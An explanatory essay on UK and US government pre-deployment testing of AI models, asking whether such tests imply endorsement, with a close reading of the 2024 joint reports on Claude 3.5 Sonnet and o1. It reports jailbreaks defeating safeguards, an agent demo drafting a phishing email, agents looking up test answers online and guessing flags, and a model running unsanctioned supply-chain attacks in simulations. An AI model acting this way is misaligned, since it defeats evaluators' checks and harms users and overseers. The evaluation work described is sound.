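# Government pre-deployment testing of AI models and implied endorsement of their release

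## The two institutes and what a pre-deployment test is

In a pre-deployment test, an outside body examines an AI model before its developer makes it generally available. Developers test their own models, and a few private research groups examine them too, as governments have since 2023. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Each started as an "AI Safety Institute", and the American body has changed its name twice since, so the labels "UK institute" and "US center" are easier to follow.

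Neither institute has the legal power to stop a release. Companies give them access by agreement, and the UK institute has said since its founding that it does not certify anything as safe. A test might still give a launch official credibility if customers, journalists or ministers take it as a sign of government approval.

### Frontier models, release, and three different judgements

A model here is a large neural network, which is software that gets its abilities from training on enormous amounts of data rather than from rules written by a programmer. ChatGPT is a product built on one. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, so it stops being one as better models appear. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, acknowledges that the term is contested and uses it to mean "the cutting edge of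 technological advancement in AI". It also leaves room for narrow systems, built for a single task, if their potential harm is high.

Release means making the model available to the general public. Usually the model stays on the developer's computers, and people reach it through an app or through a paid connection that lets other software send it requests. The developer can then watch how people use it, tighten the restrictions or withdraw it. Some developers instead publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Anyone can then download and run the model, and the developer can't withdraw it. Release is often gradual, and a company may use a new model in-house or give chosen customers access before the general launch. "Pre-deployment" means before general availability, though both institutes also test models after that point.

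Much of the confusion about these tests comes from running together three judgements that have little to do with one another.

The first is a capability evaluation, which measures what a model can do on set tasks. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes an early example, in which a series of language models answered 101 microbiology questions. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. These scores are some evidence of what a model knows, but not of whether it would share that knowledge with a person with bad intentions.

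Developers add measures called safeguards to stop a model from giving harmful help to such a person. Testers examine safeguards by trying to defeat them. When the UK institute and the company Faculty AI did this, they got past one model's safeguards immediately by making basic changes to the wording of a request. More elaborate tricks, known as jailbreaks, took a couple of hours, and fairly unskilled attackers could carry them out.

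Whether a model is fit for release is a third question, which the first two kinds of result cannot settle. Someone has to judge how much risk is acceptable, who will probably use the model, what those people could already do without it, and what the public would lose if it were not released. The UK institute's early comparison of language models with web search shows the difficulty. In many instances the two gave users about the same level of information. In some cases the models could coach users through a problem as a search engine could not, but they were wrong so often that they might leave a novice worse off. A company could treat that finding as a reason to release a model or to wait. The government's founding paper accordingly defines an evaluation as an assessment that "does not constitute a pass/fail test".

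### Bletchley and after

The British body came first. In April 2023 the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary announced a government taskforce on advanced AI with initial funding of £100 million. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, recalled in the UK AI Safety Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024) that in June 2023 the responsible department employed only one AI researcher. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical staff.

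The temporary taskforce became a permanent institute that autumn. The Prime Minister announced the change on 26 October, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the Technology Secretary to a House of Lords committee. The institute launched on 2 November at Bletchley Park, where Britain was hosting the first global AI Safety Summit. On the same day, ten countries, the European Union and a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of that session, describes developers as responsible for devising and conducting safety tests, and governments as having an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders also evaluate frontier models, before and after deployment.

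The American counterpart grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The Commerce Department housed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that works on measurement and writes voluntary standards. The institute launched in February 2024, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). In April, the British and American governments signed a memorandum committing the two bodies to work together on testing. On 29 August 2024, the US institute signed its first agreements with developers, one with Anthropic and one with OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after public release.

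The names since then are easier to take in as a table.

| Body | Name | From |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Foundation Model Taskforce, then Frontier AI Taskforce | 2023 |
| | AI Safety Institute | 2 November 2023 |
| | AI Security Institute | 14 February 2025 |
| US center | U.S. AI Safety Institute | Launched February 2024 |
| | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Announced 3 June 2025 |
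| | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | In use by 12 October 2026 |

The American center's latest name follows an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which directed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the new term covers what the existing legal definition of AI already covered. The new name therefore did not extend the center's work to a new class of systems.

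The UK institute sits inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, under a cabinet minister. The US center is formally a Commerce Department unit, and MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, noted in 2025 that it would stay within NIST, but the White House has since become more involved in running it. The Commerce Secretary invited two White House officials to co-manage the center in the spring of 2026, and by October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior staff to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. That story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*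 (2026), also puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the UK institute's. The center had no permanent director at the time, and the head of NIST was filling in.

### How a test runs

Pre-deployment testing depends on voluntary access, which a developer grants and may refuse. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* recounts that before the Bletchley summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised the UK pre-release access to their latest models. The American agreements of August 2024 serve the same purpose. The testers also choose which models to test. In February 2024 the UK institute said it could not evaluate everything that companies released, so it chose models by estimated risk, using the computing power used in training and the model's expected accessibility as rough guides. The testers receive one particular build, the tested version,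 and the developer may keep changing the model while they work.

Models with published weights are the exception, because anyone can download them without permission. The US center's current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of one such model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

Once they have access, the testers adapt their tools. They need software that sends tasks to the model, records the answers and scores them. The UK institute wrote its own, called Inspect, and in May 2024 made it free for anyone to use. Testing a model as an agent, meaning a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, also requires a program that gives the model a web browser, files and other tools, and feeds the results back to it. Clumsy work at this stage makes a model look weaker than it is, so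 testers who want to know the worst it could do have to help it perform well. The founding paper listed this problem, which it called the "evaluation-capability gap", among those the institute might study. The institute evidently took it seriously, since by May 2024 its own agents ranked among the top three teams on GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants.

In the UK institute's 2024 account, testing starts with automated question sets, which are broad and shallow, and testers use the results to decide where human effort should go. Domain experts then red-team the model, probing its abilities and trying to break its safeguards. Human uplift studies compare what people can accomplish with the model to what they can accomplish with existing tools such as a search engine. In agent evaluations, testers give the model a goal and see how far it gets.

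A demonstration that the research group METR contributed to the 2023 summit illustrates the last kind, the agent test. METR told an agent to steal the login details of a university student, who had volunteered for the exercise. The agent made a plan, researched the student accurately and drafted a convincing email. But it failed to finish setting up an account to send the email from, and its fake university website was not very persuasive. The UK institute cautioned that the summit demonstrations were meant to show policymakers the state of the field and should not be treated as robust evaluations. Still, the result, like that of a typical agent test, is a record of which steps the model completed and where it got stuck.

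Next the testers tell the developer what they found. The US center planned from the outset to work with its British partner to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements. The UK institute gives its feedback without any warranty that it is accurate. The disclaimer may be legal boilerplate, but it means that a developer that launched a model because of a reassuring result could not hold the institute responsible if that result proved wrong.

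The developer then decides. It can strengthen the safeguards, postpone the launch, or release the model unchanged.

Finally, the institute, the developer, both or neither may publish an account of the test. Developers typically do so in the system card, the document that describes a new model's abilities, risks and testing. The UK institute said in 2024 that it would publish only some of its results, withholding proprietary and security-sensitive material, and it keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. Its first pre-deployment test became public through a remark in the Chancellor's Budget in early 2024. The progress report that May confirmed that the test had happened but did not name the model or give any findings. Later that year the two bodies were far more open, publishing joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. By November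 2026 the US center had stopped publishing its research.

### Why a test is not a licence

The UK institute's founding paper, which the government published on the day the institute launched, states that it "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". The paper also says that the goal of evaluations is not to designate any system as "safe", and that the institute "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Three months later, the institute itself wrote that it was "ultimately not responsible for release decisions" by the companies whose systems it evaluated. The American center's authority is similarly limited, since its mandate rests on voluntary agreements and it belongs to an agency that writes voluntary standards.

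The AI institutes differ from a licensing body such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company may not sell a new prescription drug in the United States until the FDA has judged the company's evidence against a legal standard and approved the drug. If the FDA does not respond, the drug stays off the market, whereas a lack of response from either institute has no legal effect on a model's launch. FDA approval also has a definite meaning, because a public body has applied a known standard and must answer for the result. The institutes have no such standard. In 2024 the UK institute described safety testing as a nascent science with "virtually no established standards of best practice".

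Cars fall somewhere in between. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need no permit for each new model, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets binding safety standards, runs crash tests and publishes the data. In 2023 and 2024, AI developers needed no licence, and neither Britain nor the American federal government held them to binding safety standards of that sort. The Ada Lovelace Institute observed that governments, with the EU and China as notable exceptions, had so far chosen not to create binding rules on advanced AI, and that several countries, including Britain, had set up safety institutes instead.

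The founding documents also include language that could suggest endorsement. The participants at Bletchley announced "a shared objective of supporting public trust in AI safety", which they planned to pursue initially through more testing. In the same 2024 document in which it declined responsibility for releases, the UK institute described itself as "a secondary check" and an extra layer of oversight. On 2 November 2023, as the founding paper explained that no evaluation would declare a system safe, the UK government's press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described the institute as "tasked with testing the safety of emerging types of AI". Someone who read only the press release could easily have expected the institute to judge whether systems were safe.

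## When a test amounts to an endorsement

An official body endorses something when it conveys its own judgement that the thing meets some standard. The endorsement is stated if the body announces that judgement, as the FDA does when it approves a drug. An implied endorsement is approval that an audience infers from an official body's involvement, even though the body has not given its approval.

Because the audience draws the inference, a test can imply endorsement even if nobody intends it to, and even after a written denial. A disclaimer affects who is to blame for the misunderstanding and may reduce the number of people misled, but it doesn't by definition mean that nobody was. Not every conclusion people draw from a test counts as an inferred endorsement. A customer who hears that a government team examined a model, and concludes that some officials now know roughly what it can do, has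 not inferred approval. When the UK institute reports that a model completed a given share of hacking tasks, it openly vouches only for the measurement.

### The model, the developer and the system

After a test, people could think the government has approved the model, its developer, or the voluntary arrangement as a whole. Evidence about one of these beliefs is often poor evidence about the others.

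Approving a model would mean that officials found it safe enough to release. The business publication Raconteur, advising companies that buy AI, wrote that the UK institute can provide a "trusted vendor" stamp for models. The institute issues no such stamp, and "vendor" describes the company that sells the model, not the model itself. The same article warned buyers to run their own checks and not defer to the institute, so even a writer who understood the limits of testing described it as a mark of approval.

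A test provides some evidence about the developer, because a company that hands over an unreleased model gives up time and some secrecy. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) quoted Ronald Lewis, who runs cybersecurity governance at the software-security company Black Duck, as saying that taking part "signals responsibility and cooperation with government". Taking part shows cooperation but doesn't necessarily show responsibility, since a company could cooperate fully with the testers and then ignore what they found. Lewis also thought that participation stimulates demand for security products by keeping buyers worried.

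Approval of the system means believing that existing oversight is adequate. The American center signed voluntary testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the government was "deepening its oversight". SecureWorld's headline described the companies as "subject to" reviews, although they had volunteered for them. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quoted a New York Times report that Britain had assigned government bodies "to ensure that A.I. models meet certain safety standards". A reader would reasonably infer that a model that failed could not be sold in Britain. This kind of endorsement can survive a bad result, because a damning report from the institute on one model might reduce readers' trust in that model while increasing their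 trust in the system.

### The charge

The charge against pre-deployment testing has three premises:

1. The launch publicly carries the news of the government's test, while the test's limits drop out of view.
2. Audiences read the news as approval.
3. A bad result would neither have stopped the launch nor changed what the public was told.

If all of these premises hold, the launch gains credibility that no test justified. If the audience learns of the test's limits, or is not swayed by news of the test, the launch gains no undeserved credibility. The last premise is the hardest to satisfy, because it fails if a bad result would have either stopped the launch or become public. Where such results do stop launches or become public, a model released without a warning has in a sense passed a test. The premise also concerns what would have happened, so a launch that followed a good result is little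 evidence of whether it is true.

Several critics have come close to saying that a test can amount to an endorsement. SecureWorld's article of May 2026 comes closest, arguing that a stamp of approval without useful findings "just creates the appearance of oversight". It proposed judging the American center by whether its assessments change what companies release, rather than by how many it has done (more than 40 at that point). Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) argued that review without consequence is not meaningful oversight, and objected to letting the companies under review help design the process. When President Trump signed an order on voluntary testing in June, Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) reported critics' warnings that the plan might offer "only performative reassurances".

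These critics mostly object to the system as a whole. They argue from how it works, and neither SecureWorld nor Hatheway offers evidence of what customers or voters concluded from a test. The same is true of Rost (2026), whose *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rated six AI governance arrangements on a scale from "strong" to "failing". Rost rated the UK institute's legitimacy "strained", the second-lowest grade, noting that the institute cannot compel disclosure, require changes or block a release. Legitimacy here means that a body publicly justifies its decisions in terms that the people affected could accept. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's judgement.

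The institutes deny that testing a model amounts to endorsing it. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung wrote as the UK institute's director and chief technology officer that its tests "are not 'government safety certificates'" and that "we never endorse the safety of a particular AI model". NIST (2026) listed the purposes of the American agreements as sharing information, encouraging voluntary product improvements and helping the government clearly understand AI capabilities. Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) lets developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before wider release, and rules out mandatory licensing or "preclearance".

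These statements all deny an explicit endorsement, which hardly anyone alleges. The UK institute's position on implied endorsement is more awkward. Since it was renamed the AI Security Institute, it has said that the science is too young for tests to serve as certification, but also, in the same passage, that independent tests verify companies' safety claims and often carry legitimacy. Critics fear that a launch can gain legitimacy from such tests.

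One well-known objection to testing runs counter to the charge that it implies endorsement. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) quoted Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warning that pre-release oversight would make innovation "move at the speed of Washington". Castro's worry only makes sense if the tests can hold up a release. Carvao also quoted Janet Vestal Kelly, of the conservative advocacy group Alliance for a Better Future, who welcomed model vetting and thought it could protect children and jobs. NIST had described evaluations of national-security risks, so Kelly was hoping for much more than the center had offered. Hers is the kind of reaction we would expect if the charge were right, though it is one advocate's reaction to a policy and not a customer's reaction to a launch.

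### How far "tested" should move a reader

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 90% chance that a new model is acceptable, meaning safe enough by the buyer's own standard. The developer then announces that the government tested it. How much the announcement should change the buyer's estimate depends on how often developers of unacceptable models make the same announcement.

Say that developers make the announcement for 95% of acceptable models and 90% of unacceptable ones. By Bayes' rule, the buyer's belief should become

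(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.905.

Now replace the announcement with a real approval, which officials give to 95% of acceptable models and only 20% of unacceptable ones. The same calculation gives about 0.977. In a batch of a thousand models, 900 of them acceptable, the numbers come out like this:

| Signal | Acceptable models that carry it | Unacceptable models that carry it | Chance that a model carrying it is acceptable |
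|---|---|---|---|
| "Tested by the government" | 855 | 90 | 90.5% |
| Official approval | 855 | 20 | 97.7% |

The error is to hear that a model was tested and respond as if it had been approved. This makes the buyer seven percentage points too confident that the model is acceptable. The buyer now thinks there is about a 1 in 44 chance that it is unacceptable, when the real chance is nearer 1 in 10. The mistake is bigger for people who start out unsure. Someone who began at 50% should move to about 51% on hearing of the test, but would jump to 83% after mistaking it for approval.

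These figures are invented, but the first two are close together because a label that nearly every leading company can use does little to separate good models from bad ones. By SecureWorld's count, every major American frontier developer was taking part in government testing by May 2026. The label could even be slight evidence against a model. The UK institute has chosen models to test by their estimated risk, so tested models may be more worrying than average. If 90% of acceptable models and 95% of unacceptable ones carried the label, seeing it should lower the buyer's confidence slightly, to 89.5%.

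### Hard cases

A crash-test agency might publish ratings without having the power to ban a car. A manufacturer could still sell a one-star car, but could hardly use the test to promote it. A five-star rating explicitly endorses one property, how well the car protects people in a crash, and buyers can reasonably rely on it for that, though not as a judgment of the brakes. A testing body can therefore avoid implying that it endorses a release without having the power to block it. This is a problem for the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 argument that testing is "only meaningful" when a regulator can refuse approval. The argument may well be right about protecting the public, but publishing the results would be enough to stop a launch from gaining unearned credibility from a test.

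The situation is nearly the reverse when a laboratory reports only to the manufacturer, which can then put "independently tested" on the box whatever the laboratory found. If the laboratory belongs to the government and buyers take the phrase as approval, all three premises hold. If the manufacturer never mentions the test, there is no endorsement, because outsiders have nothing to infer one from. If the manufacturer mentions tests only after good results, the word "tested" does carry information, at least for a buyer who knows about the habit.

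The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) placed AI in this second situation, with safety claims resting "entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies choose. That goes too far, because two governments also run tests. But the American process under the June order shares some features with the laboratory. The benchmark is classified, and the order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The director of the National Security Agency also decides which models count as covered frontier models, using a threshold that the same security agencies set. Mingyan Liu argued in the Federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that combining those roles weakens the framework's credibility because no qualified outsider can catch errors. A buyer who doesn't know about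 this arrangement may still find the label quite credible.

A developer that refuses testing gets no endorsement of its model, because no officials were involved, but people can still learn something from the refusal. With the figures above, 45 acceptable models and 10 unacceptable ones lack the "tested" label, so a buyer who notices its absence should lower their confidence that the model is acceptable from 90% to about 82%. This drop is much larger than the half-point rise for a tested model, because nearly all models have the label. The inference would be unfair to a developer whose model was not eligible. According to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift* (August 2026), American officials at first told companies that the voluntary process would not cover US models with published weights, and then reportedly prepared to include them.

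Defenders of voluntary testing count on companies to take part because refusing could hurt their reputations. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argued that companies would take part to avoid a headline such as "AI Lab Bypasses Federal Testing; Cyberattacks Proliferate". The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) pointed out that developers could apparently override the government's concerns and release anyway, but risked a legal and financial backlash if they went ahead without "the government's blessing". The word "blessing" treats the test as approval. If skipping the test damages a company's reputation, taking it must help that reputation by comparison, so defenders can't have the pressure without the credit. That credit is fair when people give it to the developer for cooperating, but it becomes an implied endorsement when they extend it to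 the model.

Ball and Frazier gave companies another reason to join, arguing that voluntary testing is their best chance of preventing a compulsory regime. Hatheway would presumably see that as a drawback. If the public comes to believe the voluntary system is adequate, that belief affects which laws get written as well as what people think of a given launch.

### Would the public know more without the tests?

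The main objection to treating a test as an endorsement is that a test can inform people without endorsing anything, and that a government that refused to test for fear of seeming to approve would leave the public knowing less. For example, in the spring of 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from general release because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, and some people dismissed the decision as publicity. Ball and Frazier note that the UK institute then found that Mythos could carry out, with some reliability, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people 20 hours. The official test gave people good reason to believe the company's claim, which was a warning about the model.

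Test results can also embarrass a developer. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. (In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people then install.) That finding is hard to read as approval of the model.

Supporters of outside testing also see trust as one of its purposes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says third-party evaluation can help validate developers' claims, support purchasing decisions and raise public trust. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) expects outside evaluation to bring in far more testers, and more varied ones, than companies have in-house. It also predicts a "race to the top" in safety practices, but attributes this to verification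 combined with transparency. Hatheway, a critic, agrees that independent evaluation builds confidence. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether tests should produce trust than about whether current tests have earned it.

The worked example left out the possibility that testing improves the models. Suppose again that 90 of the 945 tested models are unacceptable, and that developers fix a third of those because of what the testers tell them. Then 885 of the 945, or 93.7%, are acceptable at launch. A buyer would be right to raise their estimate from 90% to 93.7%, but 97.7% would still be too high. SecureWorld reported that Anthropic patched weaknesses the American center had found. How often this happens, and whether the fixes ever make an unacceptable model acceptable, are empirical questions.

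The objection works against anyone who wants governments to stop testing, but it is weaker against the charge that testing implies endorsement, which concerns what the public hears. A test may tell officials a great deal while customers learn only that it took place. The purposes that NIST listed include understanding "in government", and the UK institute withholds its sensitive results. There are good reasons for that secrecy, but it means that a test may reassure people who don't know what it found.

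Banks may be among the first customers for whom this matters. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks*, written in August 2026, predicted that banks could treat the voluntary federal assessments as something close to a "seal of inspection". Banks already ask technology suppliers for proof of security reviews, and a federal test would fit easily into the same paperwork. The article advised them to ask which findings the vendor could share, and whether the version on sale was the one the government had tested. Banks could not look up the rules of the test, however. The White House finalised its framework at the start of August but, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), had still not released it in September.

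## What the joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 found and disclaimed

The two institutes first published joint results in late 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. The upgraded Sonnet kept the name of the model Anthropic had released that June, and OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering. Both models are now long out of date, but the reports describe in detail what a government test consisted of and what the testers asked readers not to infer from it.

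Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and US AISI and UK AISI (as they were then known) published their report four weeks later, on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the second report, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), came out thirteen days later, on 18 December. Both developers saw the institutes' initial findings before launch. Before the second report came out, the public could learn from o1's system card (OpenAI, 2024) that the institutes had tested the model, but the card left out the results.

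MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) fairly puts "joint" in quotation marks, because each institute ran its own tests. The two did work together on methods and on interpreting the findings.

### What each institute tested

Both reports cover biology, hacking, and software and AI development. The Sonnet report also covers safeguards, which the institutes did not test for o1.

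To help interpret the scores, the institutes ran the same tests on models already on the market. They compared the new Sonnet with its June predecessor, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview (an early version of o1), though not with all three on every test. For o1, they also included the new Sonnet in the comparison. If a new model is no better at hacking than models anyone can already use, it probably gives criminals little new ability.

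The hacking tests were "capture the flag" challenges, a format from competitions for human hackers. The model has to break into a system or take a program apart to find a hidden string of characters, the flag, which a computer can check automatically. The US center used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges that Stanford researchers collected from four professional-level competitions. The UK institute used 47 challenges, 15 from a public competition and 32 that it kept private, partly to make the answers less likely to appear in a model's training data.

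British experts graded each of the 47 tasks by the skill a person would need to solve it. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer who knows little about security, and a "cybersecurity apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience. The scale goes up to well-resourced nation states, but most of the tasks were at the two lowest levels, only two reached expert level and none went higher. The tests could therefore show whether a model hacked like a beginner, but little about how it compared with a professional and nothing about how it compared with a state.

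The institutes gave each model ten attempts at each hacking task and counted the task as solved if at least one attempt succeeded, a measure they called Pass@10. It suits hacking because an attacker usually knows at once whether an attempt has worked and can try again. It also gives full credit for rare successes. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten, if the attempts are independent. In the Cybench tests, o1 solved one cryptography challenge in all ten attempts, another in three and a third in one, and each counted as one solved task.

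The main scores were as follows, with the best reference model's score in brackets.

| Test | Run by | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, solved within ten attempts | US center | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| "Technical non-expert" hacking tasks, within ten attempts | UK institute | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| "Cybersecurity apprentice" hacking tasks, within ten attempts | UK institute | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
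| Improving a machine-learning program, where 100% is the best human result | US center | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering tasks, average per attempt | UK institute | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning tasks, average per attempt | UK institute | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Sonnet was usually slightly better than earlier models, while o1 matched or trailed them except on Cybench. There o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges, including every one that any other model solved and three, all in cryptography, that no other model did. Its ten-point lead is uncertain because each score has a standard error of about eight points, but the choice of tasks is less likely to explain why o1 solved everything the others did and more. When scores are averaged over single attempts, o1's lead over the best reference model falls to less than five points. No model solved any of the 16 challenges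 that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

The UK institute also had people help Sonnet with tasks it had failed, to find out how much help it needed. On the hardest of these tasks, Sonnet consistently found two of the three weaknesses in the target system but couldn't exploit the most important one, even with extra hints.

The UK institute ran its own biology tests but published no findings for either model, so only the American results are public. The US center used five sections of LAB-Bench, a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory skills whose creators had also recorded how PhD-level scientists did. Sonnet was clearly worse than the scientists at planning gene-cloning work, troubleshooting lab protocols and reading figures. It was about as good at reading tables, and slightly better at interpreting DNA and protein sequences when it could run code. The center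 found o1 weaker than the scientists on everything except tables, though it caught up on the cloning questions when the testers used its most frequent answer from twenty attempts.

For o1, the center also rewrote some of the sequence questions so that the model had to produce an answer instead of picking one. Scores mostly fell, but some of the answers marked wrong were off by only one, such as 380 instead of 379. Multiple-choice scores can therefore overstate a model's ability, while strictly marked written answers can understate it.

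The US center used variants of publicly known jailbreaks to get Sonnet to comply with most of the harmful requests it tried. The UK institute judged that Sonnet's safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person from getting answers to malicious questions. Both added that earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' models, and that developers and others have safeguards outside the model, which the institutes had not assessed.

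### How far to trust the scores

All the agent scores depend on the software that connects the model to its tools. The institutes kept that software simple and let it run until the model succeeded or reached its message limit.

Cybench scores depend heavily on the set-up. Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the challenges without guidance. The US center got 26% from the same model on an average attempt, and 32.5% with ten attempts. It scored the October version at 32.5% in November and 35% in December, while Princeton HAL's *Cybench Leaderboard* gives that version 20%. On the machine-learning test, the same version of Sonnet fell from 57% in the first report to 49% in the second, after the center changed the number and length of the attempts. That eight-point drop is as large as many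 of the gaps in the table.

The set-up also favoured Sonnet. For the first report, the institutes tuned their agents to work well with the two Claude models so that they would not underestimate the new one. For o1, the UK institute fixed serious errors in its software-engineering agent after trial runs with Sonnet and GPT-4o, but made no further adjustments to raise scores. This may explain some of the gap on those tasks, where o1 scored 50% and Sonnet 67%.

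The o1 build that the institutes received also made mistakes when it called tools and formatted its output. The testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover, and they warned that a version better suited to using tools might do better on many tests. In one UK exercise, where the model has to get answers from tools that may be broken, the tested o1 succeeded 24% of the time, against 73% for o1-preview, the earlier and generally weaker model. It seems unlikely that o1 was that much worse at reasoning, and the tool-calling faults plausibly explain part of the gap. OpenAI wrote in its system card that the released o1 followed formats and instructions better than a near-final build. If the institutes tested a build like that one, customers received a model that had improved in the areas that lowered the tested build's scores.

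The institutes also described their period of access as limited, and they spent far less on each task than hiring a human expert would have cost. They expected users to find better techniques after release, and the UK institute wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities.

Later evidence suggests that these cautions were justified. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares simple agents with the best ones on a public software-engineering benchmark. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the best agents raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The joint reports came out at that time and used a simple agent. The benchmark didn't test hacking, but there's no obvious reason why better agents wouldn't have raised hacking scores too.

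The reports also contain small errors. The opening summary of the o1 report's hacking section gives o1's score on apprentice-level tasks as 46%, which was Sonnet's score, while the results section and the web summary give 36%. The Sonnet report gives two release dates for the same model, 10 and 22 October. The US center described nine machine-learning tasks for o1, but the table has results for only eight, and the published average covers those eight. These errors don't change the overall picture, but they do make the reports look rushed.

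A year later, the US center searched its records for cheating. It found that someone had accidentally left the solution to one Cybench challenge in a configuration file that agents could read, and that some models had looked up answers on the web. NIST reported in November 2025 that the models that succeeded with web searches were OpenAI's later models o3 and GPT-5. The center's search tool found no such cases for the Claude 3.5 models. Agents of every kind, including o1, had also tried guessing the flags, but the guesses never worked.

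### What later models did to the scores

When o1 came out, it ranked first of the 86 models that the research group Epoch AI was tracking. By mid-2026, it ranked 124th of 248, according to Epoch AI's *o1*.

Cybench soon stopped being a useful measure of the best models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model solved all the challenges Anthropic ran, 35 of the 40, at the first attempt. The US center had given o1 ten attempts per challenge, and it solved 45%. *CT0* (2026), which allows three attempts, shows the best systems rising from under 20% to above 80% in two years. Its scores are not comparable with the center's, but they also show improvement.

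The British tests showed the same trend. By 2025 models could finish apprentice-level tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024, and one had completed tasks that usually need a person with more than ten years' experience. In another set of challenges, for which the institute published results in February 2026, the strongest models solved nearly all those of medium to high difficulty, according to *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026). o1 is near the bottom of the institute's chart of how long a hacking task each model can manage, which The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reproduced. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that testing firms were building new benchmarks because fixed sets of challenges no longer capture what the best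 models do in realistic settings.

So the modest hacking scores of 2024 were reassuring for a year or so at most. As the institutes had said, the scores described two models at one point in time.

The joint reports, both public by December 2024, showed both models doing worse than human experts on most of the biology questions. Biology was also the one area where the UK institute withheld its results. The institute later disclosed in its trends report that models had overtaken its PhD-level baseline on open-ended biology questions at the beginning of 2024, months before either joint report. It also dated the first AI-written protocols for workable experiments to late 2024. The published biology results were probably more reassuring than the withheld ones, though the two sets of questions are different and the trends report does not give separate scores for Sonnet or o1. The institute may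 also have had good security reasons to withhold its results.

### The disclaimers, clause by clause

The institutes placed a disclaimer near the front of each report. In the one for o1, they first state that they assessed a pre-deployment build and that an updated one might produce different findings. In a separate note on limits, they add that this build lacked the full set of "mitigations" that OpenAI would include in the public release, and that they make no claims about other versions. Because of the added mitigations, the public model was probably harder to misuse than the tested one. It may also have been more capable, because the tested build had tool-calling faults. A reader could easily miss the difference between the two models, because the methods section identifies the tested one as "a version of o1 released on Dec 5, 2024".

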